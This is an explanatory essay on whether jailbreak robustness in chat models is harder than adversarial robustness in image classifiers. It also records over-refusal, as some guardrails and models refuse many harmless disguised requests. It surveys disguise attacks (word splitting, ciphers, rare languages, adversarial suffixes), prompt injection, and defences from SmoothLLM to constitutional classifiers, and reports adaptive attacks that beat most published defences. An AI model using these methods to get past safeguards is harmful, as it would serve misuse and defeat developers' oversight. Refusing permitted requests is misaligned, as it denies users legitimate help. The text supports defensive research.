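Image classifiers have withstood attacks best when trained on altered pictures with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the record accuracy under attack is about 75 per cent. For the larger ImageNet collection, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network that classified 83.9 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 71 per cent when an attacker could shift each colour value by 4/255. The network had about a billion weights and was trained on about 5 billion examples.

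In adversarial training, the program looks for the most damaging change in a set of allowed ones. Zaremba and colleagues define this set, T, as the transformations an attacker may use that leave the correct response unchanged, a definition broad enough to cover chat models. For an image classifier, T contains every change within the perturbation bound, and PGD can find one close to the worst case. For the toy assistant, T contains every translation, split, cipher and rewording of a penguin question that the model can read. People can usually tell whether a message belongs to this set, but no program can search all of it efficiently. Developers therefore train on the attacks they know, and users find others, a cycle that Zaremba and colleagues compare to whack-a-mole.

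Whether training on one disguise helps against the next depends on what the model learns. If the toy assistant learns to work out what the user is asking for before deciding whether to answer, it should also refuse harmful requests in new disguises. It might instead learn to decline anything that looks like a cipher, which would not help against translation and would block harmless puzzles. Broomfield and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains why Claude Sonnet often refused harmless requests disguised in pictures. Over-refusal seemed worst for formats, such as ciphers, that are probably more common in safety training than in the rest of a model's training.

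More recent evidence is encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Other models wrote the attacks, and half of the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra had high refusal rates on these sets. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several messages and differed considerably from those used in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

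According to the system card, the fixed prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to score lower. The results also cover jailbreaks in general, and disguised requests may be easier or harder to stop than other kinds. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, so the gain did not come from refusing more of everything.

OpenAI uses a similar method against prompt injection, in which an attacking model called GPT-Red keeps producing new attacks for training. GPT-Red searches approximately for the worst case, as PGD does in image training. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent. No one can say how much of T such an attacker covers, because no one has described the whole set.

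### Training on internal activations

Developers can also train on the network's internal activations, so they don't have to list disguises. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) names two such methods, latent adversarial training and short-circuiting.

Latent adversarial training leaves the text unchanged but disturbs the model's activations, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely despite the disturbance. Activations, like pixels, can change in small steps, so the training program can use gradients to find the most damaging disturbance of a given size, which it cannot easily do with words.

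Short-circuiting, also known as circuit breaking, targets the internal states that accompany harmful output. *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes it as interrupting the model when such states appear. If a question split into pieces and a question written in Zulu lead to the same state before the model answers, one intervention could stop both.

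Studies of models' internals give some support to this idea. Ball and colleagues found that a correction computed from one type of jailbreak also worked against others, which suggests that the attacks share a last step. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in rare languages produce a weaker signal of harm, so a method that reacts only to strong signals could miss them.

### Random changes and certified guarantees

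Randomised smoothing protects an image classifier by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, classifying each copy and taking the most common label. A small perturbation can change only a limited share of the labels. If "cat" wins by a large enough margin, one can prove that no perturbation below a certain size would change the result. This certified guarantee covers every attack within the bound, including those not yet invented. It does not extend beyond the bound, as Song and colleagues showed when they used newly drawn digits to get around another kind of certified defence.

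Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM*. Their program makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the chat model on all of them. It then checks which replies are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority.

The method relies on adversarial suffixes being easy to break. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10 per cent of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix, which is usually enough to disable it. Without a defence, the suffix attack succeeded on 98 per cent of requests with Vicuna and about half with Llama 2. When the defence used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1 per cent.

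Let α be the probability that the random changes disable the attack in one copy. With N copies, the chance that the defence stops the attack is

P(stopped) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

If α, the chance that a single altered copy stops the attack, is 0.8, a majority vote among 11 copies stops it about 99 per cent of the time. If α is 0.2, the same vote stops it only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single copy. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, so it strengthens the defence when α is above 0.5 and weakens it when α is below 0.5.

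Disguised requests that a model can read tend to survive small changes to the text. A model can still rejoin "pen" and "guins" if one letter is wrong, just as it can read a question with a typo. Heavier changes would eventually make the request unreadable, but they would also make harmless questions unreadable.

SmoothLLM also has a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change, and they use this to calculate the chance that the defence succeeds. The guarantee for image classifiers assumes only a limit on the size of the perturbation. SmoothLLM's guarantee does not cover a prompt that still works after random changes.

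In the original tests, SmoothLLM helped against PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the request in fluent language. The attack's success rate halved on Vicuna and GPT-4 and fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Most of these reductions were smaller than those against suffix attacks.

A later test by Wang and colleagues on Llama 3 8B shows the difference more clearly. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of a suffix attack from 13 to 2 per cent, but the rate for a splitting attack rose from 10 to 15 per cent. That rise is five requests out of 100 and may be chance. For requests in Bengali, the rate fell from 4.4 to 3.2 per cent. SmoothLLM had the worst average of all the guardrails tested, with 30.3 per cent of attacks succeeding, compared with 23.7 per cent with no guardrail. One multi-turn attack accounts for the increase, because its success rate rose from 22.7 to 89.3 per cent. Across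 the other attacks, SmoothLLM barely changed the average, which was 23.0 per cent with it and 23.8 per cent with no guardrail.

SmoothLLM's random changes to the prompt also make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss by using the altered copies only for the vote, then having the model answer the original prompt if it was voted safe. Each question still requires running the model many times. Wang and colleagues also list SmoothLLM among the guardrails that wrongly block harmless prompts relatively often.

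### Rewriting the request in a standard form

Some image defences try to clean the picture before the classifier receives it. Zaremba and colleagues describe one that adds random noise, then uses a generative model trained to remove noise, in the hope that this also removes the perturbation.

A disguise is not noise, so removing it requires understanding the message. Broomfield and colleagues use a language model for this in their guardrail, which handles a prompt in three steps:

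1. A rewriter turns the prompt, including any pictures, into a plain English instruction without answering it.
2. The chat model replies to the plain version.
3. If that reply is a refusal, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the chat model answers the original prompt.

The rewriter would turn the split penguin question into "Where do penguins nest?", which the toy assistant has learned to decline. The assistant doesn't need to learn anything about splitting, because the guardrail addresses mismatched generalization by converting an unfamiliar kind of request into one that safety training already covers. Harmless requests are unaffected, because the final answer responds to the original wording.

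Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o and compared it with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia. The table gives percentages.

| | GPT-4o alone | With NeMo Guardrails | With the rewriting guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 44 | 7 | 6 |
| Harmless requests refused | 13 | 42 | 17 |

The two guardrails stopped about the same share of attacks, but NeMo tripled the number of harmless requests refused, while the rewriting guardrail raised the share refused by four percentage points. These harmless requests used the same disguises as the attacks, so ordinary users would see much lower refusal rates.

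The test covered only two attacks, both of which spread the words of a request over several pictures. The researchers chose them because GPT-4o was most vulnerable to them. The same approach should work for rare languages and ciphers, but the test didn't include them.

This defence depends on the rewriter's ability to decode disguised requests. Suppose an operator saves money by using a small rewriter that can't decode a certain cipher. It might turn the disguised penguin question into nonsense or into a harmless question about something else. The chat model would have no reason to refuse this version, so the guardrail would pass on the original, which the larger chat model can decode and answer. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the model it protects, and used GPT-4o for both. This makes the guardrail expensive, because a harmless request needs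 three runs of a large model, one each for the rewriting, the trial reply and the real answer.

The rewriter is also a language model that receives the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Zaremba and colleagues similarly mention that when a defence paraphrases the input, an attacker may find a prompt whose paraphrase is itself the attack.

### Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs

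An input classifier is the closest equivalent of the detectors that image researchers put in front of networks to catch altered pictures. Tests by Wang and colleagues show how much a classifier's success depends on the kind of attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each input filter let through. The tests used 100 requests each for the suffix and splitting attacks, and 315 requests in Bengali.

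| Input filter | Suffix | Splitting | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama Guard | 39 | 84 | 95 |
| Prompt Guard | 8 | 94 | 100 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 50 | 80 |
| SelfDefend, judging intent | 7 | 13 | 58 |
| GuardReasoner | 0 | 36 | 35 |

Every filter missed more of the disguised requests than of the adversarial suffixes. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, so it catches many suffixes but not a fluent Bengali sentence. The other filters check the content, and a suffix leaves the harmful request in plain English, where they can detect it.

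A request that a filter misses does not necessarily get a harmful answer. WildGuard let through 80 per cent of the Bengali requests, but Llama 3 gave a harmful answer to only 4.4 per cent. That was the same rate as without a filter, so WildGuard added nothing to the model's own safety in Bengali.

The two filters that did best against disguises both analyse the request before judging it: SelfDefend summarises the user's intention, and GuardReasoner reasons step by step. GuardReasoner caused some of the longest delays and used the most memory, while SelfDefend blocked harmless prompts comparatively often. Another version of SelfDefend had the highest rate of wrongly blocked prompts, 22.1 per cent on a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

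### Why checking the answer helps

A user can disguise a question about penguins in many ways, but a useful answer in plain English has to contain facts about penguins. An output classifier that detects those facts does not have to decode the question, because the chat model has already done so.

The attacker can respond by asking for a disguised answer, but the model then performs worse because it has to solve the problem and encode the solution at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split the request and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that better disguises could preserve more of the model's ability.

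### Constitutional classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built Anthropic's first large system of this type, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated example requests and answers for each kind, and the researchers added variants by translating and rewording them and by applying known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on these examples. The output classifier updates its prediction with each token and can stop an answer partway through.

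In effect, this is adversarial training applied to the classifiers rather than the chat model. A developer can make a classifier strict about a narrow subject without changing how the chat model behaves on other subjects.

The researchers first tested a prototype meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

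An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons content, was much less disruptive. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 per cent. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86 per cent for the safety-trained model alone to under 5 per cent with the classifiers. These attacks used techniques that the researchers had not used to produce training variants, so training on some disguises did protect against others. Attackers who study a finished system may still succeed more often than a set of attacks prepared in advance.

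Sharma and colleagues also compared the parts of the system on a sample of the attackers' prompts. About 14 per cent succeeded against the safety-trained model alone. This rate is low partly because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well stopped most of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5 per cent.

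An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Few conversations involve topics close to chemical weapons, so even an imprecise classifier would seldom block the average user. Sharma and colleagues note that wrongful refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

### Judging the answer together with the question

The first system's output classifier checked answers without the user's question, which was a weakness. Suppose a user tells the toy assistant to call penguins "waiters" and then asks where waiters nest. An answer saying that waiters nest on sea ice is odd but doesn't mention penguins, and only the user's message shows that "waiters" means penguins.

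Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had used substitutions and metaphors in this way, and had also scattered fragments of a request through a longer text. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This also helps detect fragmented requests, because the model often reassembles the fragments when it starts to reply.

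They then reduced the cost in two stages. First, a cheap classifier screened all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, a probe took over the screening. The probe computes a weighted sum of the chat model's own activations:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already computed h to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier.

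| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Added computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found too few of these to rank the three newer systems. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in the 198,000 queries against the final version, so finding only one could be luck. But across all three newer systems, they found eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's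 rate. This comparison is approximate because the systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards also changed.

Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort.

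A small filter can miss a smuggled request that only the larger chat model can decode. A probe may still catch it, because it uses the chat model's internal activations. In earlier experiments with ciphers, probes recognised harmful requests when the model could decode them, but did little better than chance when it could not. These failures matter less, because a model that can't decode a request can't usefully answer it. Probes and external classifiers also tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, combining a probe with a small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

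Anthropic still relies on classifiers for its strongest public models. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Anthropic's 2026 system card for them reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Those requests test ordinary refusal more than resistance to disguise, but the results show why a developer might not want to depend on training alone.

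### Reasoning before answering

An image classifier normally performs the same fixed calculation for every picture, but a reasoning model can use more computation on a difficult prompt by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps offer a defence against disguised requests, because the model may restate the request in plain words. Once the toy assistant has written "the user wants to know where penguins nest", the request is in a form that the assistant was trained to decline.

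Reasoning also helps the attacker, since a model that reasons for longer can decode more heavily disguised requests. Longer reasoning therefore works as a defence only if it improves refusal more than it improves decoding. Zaremba and colleagues saw both effects in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In some tests, a little reasoning made attacks more successful, apparently because the models needed it to follow the attacker's instructions, but the success rate fell again with more reasoning.

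The clearest results came from tasks with exact rules. The researchers gave the models arithmetic problems and told them to ignore an accompanying passage, in which an attacker tried to make them answer 42 or some other wrong number. When attacks relied on many examples, their success rate at any given length tended towards zero as the models reasoned more. The models had received no training against these attacks.

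Reasoning also helped against 35 known jailbreaks, which the researchers combined with 60 forbidden requests. In a separate test, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. The average was close to 16 at all three settings in between, so the improvement was not steady. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other settings, 36 per cent worked at the lowest and 19 per cent at the highest.

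More reasoning made little difference when an attacking model could freely reword harmful requests. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every setting. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, because the rewording often removed the harmful purpose and left a question that the policy might allow. If someone asks the toy assistant which birds breed on Antarctic ice, thinking longer will not settle whether this counts as a penguin question. Reasoning should help more when a question is only split or encoded, because the question is less ambiguous once the model has decoded it.

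The main drawback of having a model reason for longer is that it uses more computation and delays the answer. Zaremba and colleagues point out that reasoning also improves a model's performance on ordinary tasks, whereas most defences reduce it. An attacker can try to make the model reason less, but the operator can detect unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when attackers could not see the reasoning. When they could, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model may write down forbidden facts while deciding whether to share them, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so.

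Longer reasoning brings limited gains on altered pictures. A version of o1 that accepts images classified more altered pictures correctly when it reasoned for longer, but it also improved on unaltered ones. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on altered pictures stayed far below its accuracy on clean ones, and that vision-language models with adversarial training were more robust. In another test, Claude classified pictures from descriptions written by a model without adversarial training, and extra reasoning brought no improvement. If a description of Athalye's cat mentions guacamole, it may lack the information needed to correct the mistake. A disguised request keeps more of the information the model needs, because the attack succeeds only if the model can recover what the user is asking.

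## Is robustness to jailbreaks harder or easier than robustness to adversarial examples?

Building a chat model that withstands every possible jailbreak is probably harder than building an image classifier that withstands every small change to a picture, and success is certainly harder to verify. Making jailbreaks rare in a working service may be easier, because the company running it can also screen answers and close accounts. People disagree about which problem is harder largely because they have different goals in mind.

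### The case for harder

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warns alignment researchers not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, meaning one they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples. Such a problem can't be easier than adversarial examples, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stalled at about 75 per cent even though image researchers had a goal that was easy to state and a test that a computer could run.

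Some systems, but not all, must resist adversarial examples in order to resist jailbreaks. An attacker can target a vision-language model by altering an image's pixels, and can fool an input filter because the filter is a classifier. A text-only assistant without a filter has an easier task in one respect, because it can misread a message and still respond safely.

Carlini also argues that nobody can state the goal for a chat model precisely enough for a computer to test it. That would take a function that equals 1 whenever a reply gives forbidden instructions and 0 otherwise. An automated search also needs a way to measure which of two failed prompts came closer to succeeding. Attackers therefore use a substitute measure, such as the probability that the reply opens with agreement. A model may resist every prompt found this way and still answer one found by other means.

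Rando and colleagues argue that newer problems such as jailbreaks are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than adversarial examples. They are harder to define partly because there is no set limit on the input, and partly because researchers give jailbreak attackers powers that would make no sense against a classifier, such as retraining a model whose weights are public. Retraining an image classifier to be inaccurate would prove nothing, but an attacker who retrains a chat model to answer forbidden questions gains something useful, even if the model gets worse at everything else.

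Robustness to jailbreaks is harder to achieve than robustness to adversarial examples because the best image defences rely on a known set of changes that an attacker is allowed to make, and developers of chat models have no such set. According to Rando and colleagues, no existing defence for chat models provides formally quantifiable security.

Evaluating jailbreak defences can also go wrong in ways that have no equivalent in image classification. Suppose researchers use a language model to judge whether replies are harmful, and the defence they are testing uses the same model to block harmful replies. The defence will get a perfect score even if the model misses half the harmful replies, because the evaluation will miss the same half. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. In 2026, Rando and colleagues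 presented their argument at the machine-learning conference ICML under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that an attack success rate combines alignment (what a model's developers taught it to refuse) with robustness (how well those refusals hold up under attack). Suppose a test has 50 disguised questions about penguins and 50 about seals. One assistant's developers forbid both subjects, and it answers 20 per cent of the questions. Another assistant's developers forbid only penguins, and it answers 10 per cent of the penguin questions and, as intended, all the seal questions. The attack success rate is 20 per cent against the first assistant and 55 per cent against the second, although the second answers a smaller share of the questions it was taught to refuse.

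### The case for easier

Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing view. A chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the user typed, so a developer could ignore the endless ways to disguise a request and focus on the model's answers.

They reply that a user can ask for harmful knowledge in harmless parts. With the toy assistant, a user might ask which Antarctic coasts are free of ice in summer, which of those have pebble beaches, and where leopard seals gather to hunt. None of the answers mentions penguins, but together they give a good idea of where some penguins nest. To prevent this, the developers would have to judge combinations of answers, perhaps across several conversations, or stop the assistant from discussing Antarctic geography at all.

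This reply works well against the claim that a model could *never* reveal something, but less well against the claim that safeguards can make misuse difficult. The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and someone who knows that much about penguins may not need the assistant.

A chat model should also answer harmless questions, so avoiding certain outputs is only half the goal. The model has to tell forbidden questions from harmless ones, much as a classifier does.

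After Carlini's talk, a questioner mentioned that some people expect text to be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might be "a lot easier", because an image can have a million continuous dimensions, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each drawn from about a hundred thousand tokens.

Counting the possible inputs gives a less clear answer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and changing each by at most 8/255 allows up to 17 levels per value, or about 10^3,780 versions of the picture. For the larger pictures that InceptionV3 takes, the same bound allows about 10^330,000. So a prompt of this length has far fewer possible forms than a large picture, but more than the small pictures on which progress on defences has stalled.

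Text is protected mainly because gradients are a poor guide to attacking it, but this also makes defences harder to test. Carlini said that two days would be enough to determine whether a defence against adversarial examples worked, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

The most practical argument for optimism is that the service around the model can also block attacks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has to get past input filters, output filters and monitoring of user behaviour, such as the number of requests. They also accept that classifiers have worked well for chat models, whereas early detectors for altered pictures mostly failed.

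Limits on accounts can help a lot when each attempt has a small chance of success. An attack that works on 1 per cent of independent tries is almost certain to succeed within a few hundred. If the company closes the account after 20 suspicious attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding falls to 18 per cent. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts or by practising on a similar model elsewhere.

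A company that offers online image recognition could limit accounts in the same way. Image researchers usually leave such measures out of their tests because they assume the attacker has the model's weights and unlimited tries. Part of the apparent advantage of chat models therefore comes from comparing a protected service with an unprotected network. Rando and colleagues add that layers of secret safeguards make a system harder for outsiders to examine, so a service can become safer in practice while researchers learn less about why.

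### Whether automated attacks now match people

Carlini describes gradient descent as essentially the only method an evaluator needs to attack an image classifier: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Ordinary software has no similar method, so people have to look for its bugs one at a time. Researchers still published many image defences that didn't work, but others could quickly show this.

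Early automated attacks on chat models were much less dependable. They were slow and needed a lot of computation, and skilled people regularly did better by trial and error, so a failed automated attack was weak evidence that a defence worked.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which take account of how each defence works. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, usually against a fixed list of old prompts or a general-purpose search with little computing power. The researchers used a lot of computing power for their own searches, and their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The table gives the highest success rate of an automated attack against each of seven defences.

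| Defence | What it does | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text for the model | above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95 |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to interrupt harmful internal states | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96 |
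| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71 |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | 95 |

In a standard test, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign. These low rates were thus almost no guide to how the defences would do against new attacks. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

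Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers tested the others against prompt injection. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

People were still better attackers than automated search in 2025. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who as a group succeeded in every scenario. On the subset of scenarios where a comparison was possible, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that a typical participant would have beaten it.

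By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people in at least one setting. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5.5 to attack other models while those models trained to resist it. The attacker was rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defender for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

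The researchers then took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, removed the human-written attacks, and had the programs write new ones against GPT-5.1. Ordinary GPT-5.5, given a single attempt, did about as well as the human contestants. GPT-Red, which could test its attacks on the defender first, succeeded in far more scenarios than the contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than people overall, because people may think of kinds of attack that it would miss.

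Prompt injection suits an automated attacker because success is often easy to check. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but judging whether a reply gives real help with something forbidden is harder. For jailbreak training, OpenAI used a rubric that scores how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. This provides the graded score that Carlini said the search would need, though the score still depends on judgement. During training, OpenAI also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the model to translate or rework it. The comparison with people did not cover jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red would find disguises that human attackers miss.

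Even a program that beats people at finding attacks isn't yet as dependable a test as projected gradient descent, which gave Mądry and colleagues much the same result from nearly every starting point. GPT-Red, by contrast, kept finding more successful attacks as it received more computing power. If a search is still improving when it stops, its failures are only weak evidence that a longer search would fail too.

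*IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a test of whether models keep to their developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The 127 workers who attacked the models could refine their attacks as they went, usually with a bounty of $510 on each combination of task and system. Extra training on tasks of this kind cut their success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 36.2 to 11.7 per cent, and an output monitor reduced it to 7.1 per cent. Some defences are therefore useful against adaptive attackers, though *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) finds that many defences that do well on fixed tests do much worse under adaptive attack.

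### Attempts to restore a bounded problem

Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying smaller problems with exact answers alongside the full one. A researcher could train a model never to reveal a certain key unless it receives a secret phrase, then measure how often attacks extract the key. This requires no judge, and the researcher knows that at least one successful input exists, so an attack that fails has missed it. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest forbidding the model to use any slur on a list, since a program can detect those far more easily than harm in general.

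They published their arguments in February 2025 and promised to revisit them after a year or more, but do not appear to have published this retrospective by early December 2026. They expected that few outsiders would break LLM defences on the scale seen in image research, because the attacks take so much computing power and effort. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences eight months after publication, which counts against that prediction. Several of that team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, however, so it may still hold for researchers with smaller budgets. The proposal for exact tasks has done better. OpenAI's training for GPT-Red includes tasks in which a model must never reveal a PIN, which closely resembles the hidden key.

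Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a numerical limit on prompts instead. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. The probability of token b after token a is roughly

P(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs)

For every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt, they combine the seven pairs into a perplexity, which is high when the pairs are rare:

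perplexity = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) ]^(1/7)

If each pair has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. The limit is 38,276, and 99.9 per cent of ordinary text stays within it. One improbable pair isn't enough to exceed it. With six pairs at 1 in 100 and one at 1 in a billion, the perplexity is only 1,000. A prompt exceeds the limit when nearly all the pairs in a stretch are improbable, as in a random-looking suffix.

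Suffixes made without regard to the limit almost never met it, so their success rate fell to about zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to use only text within the limit. The table shows average success rates on 300 harmful requests across ten open models.

| Attack | Change to the request | No limit (%) | Adapted to the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random-looking suffix inside a prepared template | 89 | 82 |
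| GCG, the method of Zou and colleagues | Random-looking suffix | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | Readable text before the request | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | Rewording by another model | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | Suffix chosen for fluency | 10 | 10 |

A filter that seemed to eliminate suffixes therefore had only a small effect once attackers adapted to it. The fluent attacks lost little because they mostly satisfied the limit already. PRS remained the strongest by a wide margin, but its template, rather than its suffix, probably accounts for some of its 82 per cent success rate. A tighter limit, strict enough to reject 5 per cent of ordinary text, worked better. In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, it reduced the success rate of PRS to only about 25 per cent.

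Boreiko and colleagues did not test split words or ciphers. The split penguin question would probably pass under their formula, because the pieces "pen" and "guins" add only a few unusual pairs to an English sentence. A long Base64 string would be more likely to fail, because it looks random throughout.

Their translation results show that the limit doesn't correspond to how readable a disguise is. When they translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 68.7 per cent in Finnish, 29.0 per cent in German and none in Chinese or Korean, compared with 0.3 per cent in English. A model that knows both languages can read a Finnish question as easily as a Chinese one, but the limit would usually exclude only the Finnish version. The rejections depend on which languages the collection contained and how the tokenizer splits them.

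The limit does let researchers compare suffix attacks on equal terms, as the 8/255 bound does for image attacks. Unlike that bound, it doesn't measure change from an original input or show whether meaning is preserved. It restricts the attacks that most resemble adversarial examples but leaves most readable disguises unrestricted.

### The record in late 2026

Chat models have become much harder to jailbreak with known methods, and this looks like faster progress than image researchers have made on CIFAR-10. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 contest, and GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time in the same scenarios. On the strongest attacks and on whole kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, it resisted from just over 50 to 89 per cent of the time, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness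 as "far from solved".

These percentages are not comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which counts a picture only if every attack on it fails. Most jailbreak figures instead give the share of attempts that succeed. If one prompt in a thousand gets an answer to any given penguin question, the assistant resists 99.9 per cent of attempts, but an attacker with enough tries will get every answer, so by image researchers' standard its robustness would be zero. Rando and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting that average resistance may have improved but saying that worst-case resistance barely has.

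Progress is also uneven across models. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the adapted PRS attack succeeded on 63 per cent of requests with Llama 2 7B and on 96 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, which came out a year later. Both are small open models whose developers could not rely on the filters and monitoring that protect a commercial service.

Anthropic has published some of the best results for such filters, but in November 2026 it said that it had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards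 developers put in place and how they test them.

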